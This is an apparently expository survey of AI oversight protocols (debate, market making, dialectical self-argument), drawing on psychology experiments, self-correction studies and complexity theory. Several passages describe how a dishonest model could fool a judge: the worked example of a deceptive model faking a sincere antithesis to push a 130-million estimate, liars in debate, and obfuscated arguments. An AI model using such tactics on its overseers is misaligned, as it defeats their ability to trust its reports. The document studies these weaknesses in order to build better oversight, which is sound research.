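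With GPT-3, the method reached 72.5% on a set of common-sense questions, compared with 58.1% for asking directly and 61.4% for a majority vote over 20 separately generated explanations. A tree had at most 18 explanations, so its advantage over the majority vote did not come from writing more of them. Accuracy fell to 68.4% when the model wrote explanations without being told which side to defend, so arguing for both answers seems to have helped. The depth of the tree made a larger difference. Accuracy was 61.3% with one level of explanations, 72.5% with two and 72.4% with three. Jung and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement at the third level partly to explanations drifting off topic.

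The solver makes the final set of beliefs as consistent as possible, so, like cross-examination, it can miss false beliefs that are consistent with each other. The method also handles only true-or-false statements. Both sets of results are best read as historical because they come from models that answered almost at once. Current models often reason at length before answering and may already do some of this checking themselves.

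### Market making

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a protocol in which the answer is a prediction about the judge. *AI safety via market making* describes two models, which can be called the predictor and the adversary. In the simplest version, the question has a yes-or-no answer:

1. The predictor estimates the probability that the judge will answer yes at the end of the exchange.
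2. The adversary makes whatever statement will move that estimate furthest.
3. The predictor makes a new estimate, taking the statement into account.
4. The two models repeat this until the estimates stop changing.

Training rewards the predictor for keeping each estimate as close as possible to the judge's final belief, and the adversary for making statements that shift the next estimate as far as possible. After training, developers use only the predictor.

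Suppose the question is whether Bali is the best destination. The predictor starts at 0.8, because Bali sounds warm. The adversary mentions the late passport, and the estimate drops to 0.2. The adversary's best next statement is that an expedited passport takes two weeks, which raises the estimate to 0.6. If the judge's belief ends there, the first two estimates were poor. Over many such questions, the predictor should learn to anticipate these arguments and start near the judge's eventual view.

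Hubinger explains the stable point by comparing it with a betting market. A share that pays one dollar if the judge ends up answering yes might cost 40 cents. A trader who knows an argument that would raise the probability of a yes to 60% can buy shares, make the argument, and earn an average profit of 50 cents per dollar spent. As long as anyone has an argument like this, the price is not stable. If the price stays still even though traders are free to say anything, no single further argument would move it much, so it already reflects arguments that nobody has made.

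Hubinger expects this to cover more positions than debate does. A debate shows the judge the best case for each of two positions, whereas a stable prediction should account for every position that could convince the judge.

An example by Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, shows why the exchange has to continue until the estimate stops changing. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.1. One fact raises it to 0.4, but a second fact, which puts the first in context, lowers it to 0.2. An informant paid for the immediate effect on the listener does best by revealing only the first fact. Market making addresses this by letting the adversary profit on the next turn from revealing the second fact and moving the estimate from 0.4 to 0.2. A good predictor would expect this and never go as high as 0.4. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh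 propose a scoring method that extends market making beyond yes-or-no forecasts, though they describe their mechanism as imperfect.

The remedy requires an adversary that optimizes only for its current turn. An adversary that planned ahead could release its information in small pieces and collect a reward for each. Hubinger accepts this requirement and sees it as an advantage over debate. He argues that it should be easier to detect whether a model plans ahead at all than whether its plans extend beyond the current debate, which is what debate would require.

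Hubinger also borrows cross-examination to deal with lies. The adversary can question stored earlier versions of itself, and if it exposes an earlier lie, the estimate moves and the adversary is rewarded. Cross-examination doesn't protect against a deceptive predictor, which is the model people will use, so Hubinger adds a separate check on the predictor during training.

### Does a stable belief have to be a true one?

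Hubinger concedes that it does not. A judge who finds some false arguments more convincing than the true ones will settle on a false belief, and the predictor will report that belief accurately. Debate has the same weakness.

A commenter on the post described a problem that market making has and debate does not. Suppose the judge has to learn the sum of 1,024 numbers but can only add two numbers at a time. In a debate, one model states the total and the sums of the two halves. The opponent picks the half it disputes, the first model splits that half again, and after ten splits they reach a single number that the judge can check. The judge can trust the other sums because the opponent had an incentive to challenge them if they were wrong. In market making, the judge has no such reason to trust a claim about half the list and would need to see about a thousand additions.

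The commenter compared market making to the complexity class NP, which contains problems whose solutions are quick to check given a short proof. Debate corresponds to PSPACE, which is thought to be much larger and contains every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own answers to smaller questions. If the predictor's totals for the two halves are right, the judge only has to add them. The predictor would learn single numbers first, then pairs, and so on up to the full list. The commenter answered that this works only when every argument leads to a simpler question. Otherwise two wrong answers can support each other, as when 8 − 5 = 2 is used to justify 2 + 5 = 8 and the reverse. It is clear which question is simpler in arithmetic, but often not in economic policy. Hubinger agreed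 that the judge has to break questions into smaller ones, and noted that amplification has the same requirement.

The exchange may also never settle. For example, suppose 700 of 1,000 coins show heads, and the judge sees only the coins that the adversary reveals and assumes that half of the others are heads. Each revealed coin moves the judge's count up or down by 0.5, so the adversary can always gain by revealing another until none are left. If the exchange ends after ten randomly chosen coins, the judge will estimate about 502 heads. A predictor that can see all 1,000 coins will then be rewarded for saying 502, although it could have said 700. This happens because the exchange was too short to contain the evidence, even though the adversary told no lies and the judge added correctly.

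Nobody seems to have trained models the way Hubinger proposed. Holmes's 2024 course project, *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, showed that existing models can play the two roles, but did not implement the training steps. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) ran complete exchanges with prompted models on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. The same model played both roles and estimated whether an answer was right, with no separate judge whose beliefs it had to predict.

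Results varied widely between models. Qwen3 models' accuracy rose by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points over their first answers, depending on the question set, while two open-weight GPT models each lost accuracy on four of the five sets. The stopping rule was also loose. An exchange counted as settled once the last three estimates lay within 0.2 of each other, so a model could move from 0.42 to 0.58, changing its answer from no to yes, and the exchange would still count as settled. Gho and colleagues report higher accuracy than debate in some comparisons, but these results provide little evidence about whether a trained predictor would learn to anticipate a human judge's settled beliefs.

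## Does one reasoner improve by arguing both sides?

The dialectic protocol assumes that a model reaches better answers by arguing against its own. Worley reported no test of this, but psychologists have studied the same idea in people for decades. They ask someone who has formed a view to think of reasons it might be wrong, a technique called "considering the opposite".

### Considering the opposite

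In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested the technique in two experiments with about 150 participants in total. One examined how people judge new evidence on a social issue, and the other how they test an impression of someone's personality. In the evidence experiment, the researchers prompted people to consider whether they would have rated a study's quality the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Having a specific question to ask themselves evidently helped people more than just wanting to be fair.

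The technique also works on experts, at least in part. People asked to estimate a number tend to stay close to any figure they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) found that experts in a real-world setting relied less on such a figure after listing arguments against it.

Later studies have not always found large effects. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* describes an experiment in which people rated a supplier after seeing a high anchor. Considering the opposite lowered the average cost rating from 6.21 to 5.75, about a third of a standard deviation, but had no detectable effect on the service rating. The cost result is borderline because it is statistically significant only in a one-sided test for a change in the expected direction.

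The opposing case also has to be believable. The review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* calls considering the opposite "widely successful" and describes a study in which participants saw data showing no link between a taste for risk and success as a firefighter. Those who explained why two different relationships might exist then read the data more accurately than those who explained only one. But a follow-up found no benefit when the alternative was implausible. A model that writes an implausible antithesis may therefore gain nothing from it.

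Most of these experiments measured bias, and a person can become less biased without getting the answer right. Researchers need questions with known answers to test whether arguing against oneself improves accuracy.

### Why two guesses can beat one

Suppose the true value is 100 and someone guesses 120, an error of +20. If their second guess is 90, an error of −10, the average is 105, which is 5 too high. If it is 110, an error of +10, the average is 115, which is 15 too high. Both second guesses are equally accurate, but averaging helps much more in the first case because the errors have opposite signs and partly cancel.

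In the second case, the average still beats the first guess, but only because the second guess was better. Picking one of the two guesses at random would also give an expected error of 15, so averaging adds nothing.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, worked out when the average of two guesses beats the first. If the first guess has a positive error e and the second has an error d, the average has an error of (e + d)/2, which is smaller in size than e whenever d is between −3e and e. For example, if the true value is 100 and the first guess is 120, averaging helps whenever the second guess is between 40 and 120. A second guess of 50 is off by 50, but it brings the average to 85, which is off by only 15.

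A bad antithesis can thus improve a bad thesis, but the margin shrinks as the thesis gets better. If the first error is +2, the second must lie between −6 and +2 to help, so a bold objection to a nearly correct answer will usually make the result worse.

The benefit also depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. Suppose the errors in the two guesses average zero over many questions, have the same typical size σ (the standard deviation), and have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the average is then σ√((1 + ρ)/2). With no correlation, averaging cuts the typical error by 29%. With a correlation of 0.5 it cuts it by 13%, and with a correlation of 0.9 by less than 3%. Averaging does not reduce a bias that both guesses share, such as placing every event 50 years too late.

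### Does contradicting yourself beat guessing again?

Herzog and Hertwig proposed having people challenge their first estimate to get a different second one, and called the method "dialectical bootstrapping". They took the name from the Hegelian sequence, with the first estimate as thesis, the second as antithesis and their average as synthesis.

The researchers asked 101 students to date 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th centuries. Fifty of the students then saw their first estimates again and were told to assume that each was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and make a second estimate. The other 51 estimated again without seeing their first answers. The researchers then averaged each student's two estimates. They also averaged each student's first estimate with those of other students, to see how much a second person would add.

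Each student's gain was the median of the percentages by which averaging reduced their error on each question. The dialectical method produced a much larger gain than a plain second guess, and a little more than half the gain from averaging with another person's guess. About a quarter of the students who used the dialectical method became less accurate.

White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the same data by comparing each student's median error before averaging with the median error afterwards. In this analysis, the advantage of the dialectical instructions disappeared. The table shows both results and how often the two estimates fell on opposite sides of the true date.

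| Second estimate | Opposite sides of the true date | Median gain per question | Median error before and after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own, guessing again | 7.9% | 0.3% | 130.5 → 125.4 years |
| Own, after considering the opposite | 13.6% | 4.1% | 130.9 → 125.8 years |
| Another person's | 17.6% | 7.1% | – |

The two measures disagree because students who simply guessed again repeated their first answer 20% of the time, compared with under 1% for those told to assume they were wrong. A repeated answer counts as a gain of zero, and enough zeros can make the median zero even when the other answers improve.

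For example, suppose a student's errors on five questions are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years, and averaging changes them to 10, 22, 20, 40 and 35. Two errors stay the same, one grows and two shrink, so the median change is zero. Yet the median error falls from 30 years to 22. In the actual data, 29 of the 51 students who guessed again had a median gain of exactly zero.

Herzog and Hertwig (2013) reply in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* that these zeros belong in the analysis, because the method is meant to overcome people's reluctance to change their minds. White and Antonakis suggest instead that people may sense when they cannot improve on an answer, in which case making them change it would achieve little. Herzog and Hertwig accept that the method's advantage depends on how accuracy is measured.

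Herzog and Hertwig have a point about hesitation, but the extra gain disappears under another reasonable measure, so it is weak evidence that the instructions work. Both sides agree that averaging two guesses from the same person helps. It is much less clear whether the second guess has to come from an argument against the first.

Other ways of getting a different second guess may work better. The debiasing review describes a study in which people estimated quantities such as the weight of a grand piano, then gave the estimate of an imagined person who disagreed with them. Averaging the two estimates helped more than it did when the imagined person agreed. The comparison is useful because both groups had to take another person's view, but only one had to take an opposing view. Herzog and Hertwig also cite earlier work in which averaging helped more when people waited before guessing again.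 A model can approximate that delay by answering again in a new session with no record of its first answer, although both answers would still share many biases from its training.

### Arguing both sides in groups

Management researchers have tested similar methods on groups that have to agree on a business plan. In dialectical inquiry, one subgroup proposes a plan, another builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two debate before the whole group settles on a final plan. In devil's advocacy, the second subgroup attacks the plan but does not have to offer another. In consensus, the group discusses the problem without assigning sides.

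Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision-Making* (1986). Judges rated the groups' plans and the assumptions behind them. The two methods that assigned sides did better than consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. However, members of the consensus groups were happier with the process.

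Later experiments contradicted parts of this. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the design with a computer business game, using 16 groups of four students and eight groups of four managers. Groups that used dialectical inquiry invested more in factories and research than the others, and participants were more satisfied with the two conflict methods than with consensus. But higher investment doesn't show that a group performed better, and Chanin and Simko complain that the field rarely tests whether plans succeed. With four conditions, only two groups of managers used each method.

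In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (1994), devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, the reverse of the 1986 result, though the devil's-advocacy groups took longer to produce their plans. Devil's-advocacy groups whose members scored low on cognitive complexity, roughly the ability to see a problem from several angles, made worse recommendations than the other groups.

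Fjermestad (2019) reviewed 52 studies from the preceding fifty years in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*. The experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while case and field studies in organisations supported dialectical inquiry. He notes that managers led the process in the organisations but not in the experiments, which could explain some of the difference. Companies that adopt an elaborate planning method may also be more inclined to report that it worked. Researchers agree more that some organised conflict is better than none. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making* that past research found both methods improved on expert plans made without opposition.

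Worley left open whether the antithesis should only deny the thesis or should put forward a rival, and these studies bear on that choice. Arguing that Bali is not the best destination resembles devil's advocacy, and arguing for Alaska resembles dialectical inquiry. The experiments lean towards the critic with no rival plan, but they involved groups of people with different knowledge, whereas a single model arguing with itself has only its own.

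### Can a model correct itself?

Early results for language models were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and then improve it. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of revision and to 89.0% after two. Some earlier studies had reported improvements, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, and those answers aren't available in real use.

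Revising its answers can make an accurate model worse, because it has few wrong answers to fix and many correct ones to spoil. Let p be the share of first answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and b the share of correct answers that it spoils. Revision improves accuracy only if f(1 − p) is greater than bp. If the model starts at 50% accuracy, f only has to be greater than b, but if it starts at 95.5%, f has to be more than 21 times b.

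Since GPT-4, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer. DeepSeek's report on its R1 models (2025) describes one, R1-Zero, that learned mainly from rewards for correct final answers. It began to re-examine its earlier steps without anyone showing it how, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. R1-Zero corrected itself without help when answering, but it had learned to do so from a program that checked its answers. The result therefore does not overturn the 2023 finding, which concerned models with no outside feedback.

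The visible checking may also help less than it appears to. In *First Try Matters* (2025), Kang, Deng and colleagues examined what eight reasoning models did after first reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. The models often kept checking the answer but rarely changed it. Training on examples with more checking mainly improved the first answer. A long passage of self-criticism is therefore poor evidence that a model seriously considered that it might be wrong.

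Models can also be worse at correcting an error when it is their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 models without this kind of reasoning training by placing the same errors either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. The models corrected far fewer of the errors in their own answers, but adding the word "Wait" after the error closed most of the gap. They were apparently able to correct these errors but needed a cue to do so. An instruction to argue for the antithesis might have the same effect.

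There is some direct evidence that a single reasoner can improve by arguing both sides. GPT-3 did better in Jung and colleagues' explanation trees when it had to argue for both answers, although a solver made the final choice between them.

*Self-reflecting Large Language Models* comes closer to Worley's full sequence, but it is largely about generating new ideas, and it uses a vote among several models to judge whether the results are valid and novel. Such a vote can show that other models rate a synthesis as original and sensible, but it cannot replace a test against known answers, because those models may share the same errors.

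The synthesis is the least tested part of the protocol for people too. In the dating experiment, the students gave two numbers and the researchers averaged them. Destinations like Bali and Alaska can't be averaged, so a model has to decide which argument is better, and that may be as hard as the original question. The small models in the study of recursive self-critique did little better than chance at this. A model could avoid this by giving each destination a probability before and after arguing the other side, then averaging the two sets. That would bring the method closer to the one tested on people, but it would give up the new third answer Worley hoped for.

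### A reasoner who wants to be right

The people in these experiments generally had no reason to prefer a wrong answer. Herzog and Hertwig designed the rewards to encourage sincere disagreement. Students had a better chance of winning an iPod if their estimates were accurate, and in the dialectical group only the better of each student's two estimates counted, so they could risk a bold second guess without losing credit for a good first one. Developers could copy this rule when they train a model on questions with known answers, but not on questions that nobody can check, where people would most need the protocol.

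A deceptive model could follow the same steps to mislead the planner. Suppose a project's true cost is 100 million. To convince the planner that it is 130 million, the model could offer 110 million as its thesis, argue that this overlooks several risks, and give 150 million as its antithesis. The average is 130 million. To the planner, the model appears to have questioned its first estimate and settled on a moderate figure. To keep the estimate near 110 million instead, the model could raise only trivial objections and propose 112 million as its antithesis.

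The evidence from people and models therefore supports using the dialectic protocol only to get somewhat better answers from a reasoner that is trying to be right. It gives no reason to expect that arguing both sides would make a dishonest model honest, or that a judge could tell a sincere antithesis from a deliberately weak one.

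## What does an opponent contribute that a single model cannot?

Arguing both sides can help a model that is already trying to be right. Debate is supposed to work even when neither model cares about the truth, because each one profits from exposing the other's lies. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that, in a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Their argument runs as follows:

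1. One model's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to look for flaws in what the other says.
2. Exposing a lie takes less ability than keeping it going.
3. The judge can follow the refutation and decides accordingly.
4. A liar therefore loses to an opponent of similar ability, and models trained on wins and losses learn to be honest.

Irving and colleagues do not prove that lying is harder than refuting a lie when the judge is human. They leave it to experiments to show whether this holds for a given kind of question.

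### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

An informal game played by Irving and colleagues suggests how an opponent might make lying harder. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. Each player may reveal one pixel per game. Suppose the photograph shows a cat and Bob has to claim that it shows a dog. Alice marks a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't accept that, so he says the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each invention commits Bob to more claims about the rest of the picture, until the two disagree about a single pixel and Alice reveals it. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew the game.

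Debate works better when the liar has to commit to an answer. In the "AI safety via debate" experiment with handwritten digits and six revealed pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. The freedom to revise an answer, which Worley wanted, therefore makes a liar harder to catch.

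The photograph also makes refutation unusually easy, since Alice can settle the final dispute by revealing a pixel. Many claims can't be tested this way. In an example from *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019), Alice claims that there are no black swans, since Bob would otherwise have found one. Bob answers that he can't find one but that they may still exist. Alice tells the judge that Bob is very clever and would have found one if there were any.

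The better Bob is at finding black swans, the more his failure to find one suggests that none exist. Suppose the judge starts out thinking it equally likely that black swans do and don't exist. If Bob would find an existing one 90% of the time, his failure lowers the probability that they exist from 50% to 9%. If he would find one only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to 47%. Giving both debaters the same ability doesn't solve this, because both may be bad at searching. Irving suggests letting a model search for a certain time and then for twice as long, to see how often the shorter search misses something the longer one finds. He notes that this works only at the margin. The comparison can't reveal a swan that both searches would miss.

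Opponents can also lose the skill of exposing lies. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both models learn to be honest, then forget how to refute lies because they no longer encounter any. One model can then start lying again and win. Training against older versions of the opponent sometimes prevents such cycles.

### Can the judge follow the refutation?

Judges may not need to understand everything the debaters do. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a long proof in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Both sides agree that the "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that its uniqueness follows from what Alice has accepted. The researchers expect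 this example to leave readers uneasy and ask whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical.

Other questions depend on many pieces of evidence at once, while a debate examines one line of argument. To settle the average height of seven billion people, two debaters who keep splitting the population in half need about 33 rounds to reach a single person. Irving's talk describes a shortcut. Alice states an average, a random draw picks one person, and Alice loses points equal to the square of the difference between her number and that person's height. If she says 1.6 metres and the person measures 1.5, she loses 0.01 points. Over many draws, she loses the fewest points by stating the true average. No similar method exists yet for a forecaster who expects rain because the day resembles many earlier rainy days.

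Judges in this kind of debate also have to accept the unusual rule that one exposed flaw is enough to lose, however convincing the debater's other points were. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge may still believe an emotionally powerful point after the opponent has shown that a weaker one was misleading.

### Why would a model argue well against itself?

In the dialectic protocol, no one is rewarded for exposing a flaw. Suppose a model recommends the first transit design to the city planner and could point out that the design's cost estimate omits the tunnels. The planner will accept the final synthesis 90% of the time if the antithesis raises only minor objections, and 60% of the time if it mentions the tunnels. If the model earns one point for an accepted synthesis, mentioning the tunnels lowers its average score by 0.3 points. In a debate, the opponent, Bob, earns the point when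 the planner rejects the recommendation, so he gains an average of 0.3 points by mentioning the tunnels.

The planner could try to reward the model for strong antitheses, but to recognise a weak one, she has to know that a better objection exists, which is what she needed to learn from the model.

A more promising reply is to reward the two sides separately. Let p be the probability that the planner assigns to the thesis at the end. The turns that argue for the thesis earn p, and the turns that argue against it earn 1 − p. The designer has to credit each turn only with the reward for its own side, because the two rewards always add up to 1. If training credited the model with the total, the quality of the arguments would not affect its reward, and any extra reward for an accepted synthesis would bring back the original incentive.

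With that change, the protocol becomes debate by self-play. Irving and colleagues already recommend using the same network for both debaters to keep them evenly matched. When the debaters can also see each other's internal states, Irving calls the pair "really just one agent with sign-flipped reward per step". The mathematics study that trained one model as both solver and critic took a similar approach. The number of opposed rewards therefore matters more than the number of models.

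The synthesis is the only part of Worley's protocol that would still add something to debate. A designer could let the model write one after the arguments end, and it might contain a third answer better than either side's. But the designer would have to avoid applying the reward for the synthesis to the earlier arguments, or the model would again gain by arguing weakly against itself.

Irving and colleagues think that adversarial reflection is a good way to reason, and that strong models may look for counterarguments internally even if nobody trains them to. This could improve a model's answers, but it doesn't give the model an incentive to show the judge the strongest counterargument.

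### What two opponents can prove to a limited judge

We can measure what the second debater adds using complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. A program H stands in for the human judge, and its running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. H returns 1 to accept and 0 to reject. In the table, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

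| Who speaks to the judge | What can be settled | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(q) | P |
| One persuader, once | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| One persuader, then one opponent | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Two opponents, many turns | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

A judge who hears from one persuader can settle any question whose answer has a short proof. Adding an opponent also lets the judge learn that a statement holds up against every possible reply, after hearing only one of them.

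For example, suppose ten counters lie on a table. Two players take turns removing one or two, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Alice claims that the player who starts can always win.

She is right. She takes one counter, leaving nine, and then answers each of Bob's moves so that the two of them together remove three. To prove this by herself, she would have to list her replies to every sequence of moves that Bob could make. He has two choices in each of three rounds, so there are eight sequences. With 301 counters there would be 100 rounds and about 10³⁰ sequences. If Alice and Bob play the game instead, the judge only has to check 201 moves and see who takes the last counter. (This game has a shortcut, because a judge can learn the rule about multiples of three. Nobody knows a comparable rule for Go.)

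With nine counters, the same claim is false. A skilled Bob proves this by always leaving a multiple of three. If he moves at random against a skilled Alice, he has to guess right three times in a row, so he exposes the claim only one time in eight. One game is good evidence about all the other possible games only when both players are strong.

Irving and colleagues prove that two opponents who play perfectly can settle any question in PSPACE by debating. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy because it assumes players with unlimited ability and a judge who applies the rules without error. The result indicates that a model trained by debate need not be limited by the judge's ability, provided that training can produce good enough play.

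### Could careful questions replace the opponent?

A single untrusted persuader can also help a judge settle any problem in PSPACE, if the judge asks the right questions. Computer scientists call this arrangement an interactive proof, with a powerful "prover" and a limited "verifier". In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that IP, the class of problems it can settle, equals PSPACE, so an opponent is not necessary in principle.

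The verifier's main tool is algebra. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if a prover describes the wrong line and the verifier tests it at one of a thousand points, chosen at random, the verifier misses the error at most one time in a thousand. Shamir's proof turns the whole computation into polynomials, which the verifier tests repeatedly at random points. This works because the curves of two different polynomials can also cross only a limited number of times.

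This method requires the judging procedure to be written as a formula that the verifier can evaluate at arbitrary numbers. If 0 stands for Alaska and 1 for Bali, the verifier may need the judge's verdict on destination 17, which no traveller can give. Irving doubts that the models could cope either, because a model that plays well on reasonable Go boards will play badly on boards scrambled by "nasty finite field constructions". *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) agrees that the method seems implausible for human judgement, because someone would essentially have to read the code that implements that judgement.

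The proof for debate avoids the problem because the debaters simply play the game. The proof relativises, meaning that it still holds if the judge consults a "black box", a source of answers, such as a person, whose workings nobody can inspect. In theory, then, an opponent makes it possible to reach the same power while asking people only ordinary questions.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, look for single-prover protocols that also relativise. They distrust debate because it needs two models with equal abilities and the right incentives. No such single-prover protocol can cover every task. If a conclusion depends on a thousand unpredictable human judgements all being right, the verifier has to check every one.

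They therefore study tasks whose conclusion stays the same when at most a small share ε of the human judgements change. One of their protocols works as follows:

1. The model carries out the task and records each question for the human, together with the answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that it can't change an entry later without detection.
3. It proves, by a standard cryptographic method, that the recorded answers lead to its conclusion.
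4. The verifier picks entries at random, and the human answers those questions.

If the conclusion is false, more than a fraction ε of the record's entries must be wrong. The protocol checks 2/ε entries at random, and the chance that it finds no errors is at most 13.5%. If ε is 5%, it makes 40 checks, whether the record has a thousand entries or a million. Repeating the protocol lowers the chance of missing every error.

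The condition is harder to meet than it looks. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model drafting a long legal contract, where one bad clause can ruin the whole document. They suggest asking several people the same question to make fragile tasks sturdier. But suppose nine people approve each of 1,000 clauses, giving 9,000 answers. Changing five answers about one clause would reverse the majority on that clause and the verdict on the contract. The task therefore tolerates at most four changed answers, and the protocol would need 4,500 checks, whereas asking one person about each clause takes 1,000. Repetition guards against careless judges but doesn't make a single fatal clause any easier to find.

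Chen and colleagues also describe a protocol that needs only one query if the source of answers is a low-degree polynomial. A database can be put into that form, but nobody has shown how to do this for human judgement. Both approaches assume that the verifier has a description of the task and lacks only the time to carry it out. Chen and colleagues leave open how to handle tasks that people don't know how to perform.

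Zhang and colleagues instead have the user carry out the checks herself, and she may make mistakes. Each check that the model's claim passes counts as evidence, and she accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. She rejects it if it fails any check. Their example is an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts.

Suppose the schedule has 200 requirements and violates exactly one. A random check finds the violation 0.5% of the time, so the organiser needs about 600 random checks to find it with 95% probability. Going through all 200 requirements is quicker. However, if she has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each requirement that is met, a perfect schedule passes all 200 checks only 13% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove the general form of this trade-off, in which more checks make a false claim less likely to pass but also make a true claim more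 likely to fail.

An opponent who has found the conflict can point to it, so the organiser needs to make only one check. The opponent's search is very useful when a conclusion depends on one detail, which is also where single-prover protocols are weakest.

### What if neither side can find the flaw?

The opponent's advantage disappears if the flaw is too well hidden. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the obfuscated arguments problem, which it credits to a 2020 post by Beth Barnes. An obfuscated argument is a long argument containing a faulty step that no participant can find.

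Their example uses a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time. Alice claims the number is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers that could be factors into ranges and says none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob has to choose a range to dispute. Alice then splits that range further, and so on until the judge can test a single number.

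Both debaters know that Alice is lying, but Bob can't say which range contains a factor. If only one of 1,000 ranges does, a random guess is right 0.1% of the time, so lying is easier than refuting the lie. Bob could presumably show the judge the quick test in this case, if the rules let him, but not every false argument is so easy to rebut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments appeared without prompting in the earlier research Barnes described.

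When Bob can't locate the flaw in Alice's argument, the judge has no good general response. If the judge always rules for Alice, dishonest debaters will learn to produce long, opaque arguments. But if the judge distrusts every long argument, honest debaters can no longer defend complicated truths.

Dialectic might do better than debate if the model is honest. The model could present Alice's argument as the thesis, state in the antithesis that the argument must contain an error it can't locate, and conclude that the number is not prime. It doesn't have to win by finding the bad range. A model trying to get the false answer accepted could use the same steps to write the long argument, make a sincere attempt to find the flaw, fail, and report that the thesis had survived a serious challenge. The judge would see an impressive but unsuccessful search, as in the black swan example. If the designer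 rewards each side separately, dialectic has exactly the same problem as debate.

An earlier proposal, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), avoids obfuscation by having the debaters write out the whole argument in a form a human could judge. For example, a model that submits a program would have to document how and why every part of it works. An honest debater with limited computing power can then win, but this gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that the debaters need to develop only the disputed part of the argument.

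### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate changes Bob's job. Bob no longer has to find the faulty step and instead estimates how likely each step is to be true. The protocol runs as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. A random draw turns Bob's probability into a yes or a no. Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
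3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
5. The protocol draws answers to the subclaims from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the current claim. If the result differs from his earlier estimate in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains points and he loses them. If it differs in the other direction, she pays him.
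6. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong, and the two repeat the process with it.
7. At the last level, a human judges the claim directly, and the same payment rule compares Bob's estimate with the human's answer.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, of which exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. He also states that exactly one is false, so his estimates agree with his view that the main claim fails. Alice sends one subclaim to the human and says that 90% is too high. She gains 0.9 points if it is false and loses 0.1 if it is true. Since nine of the ten subclaims are true, her average gain is zero.

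Alice can therefore gain from an obfuscated argument only if she can tell where Bob's probabilities are wrong. Otherwise, her only reward is the small one at the start, which she earns by agreeing with Bob's first estimate. When his estimates are good, that reward favours the correct answer.

Alice also needs protection, because Bob could defeat a correct argument by doubting every part of it a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prevent this with two assumptions. Provability means that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim correctly. Stability limits how quickly small doubts add up, so that if each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number.

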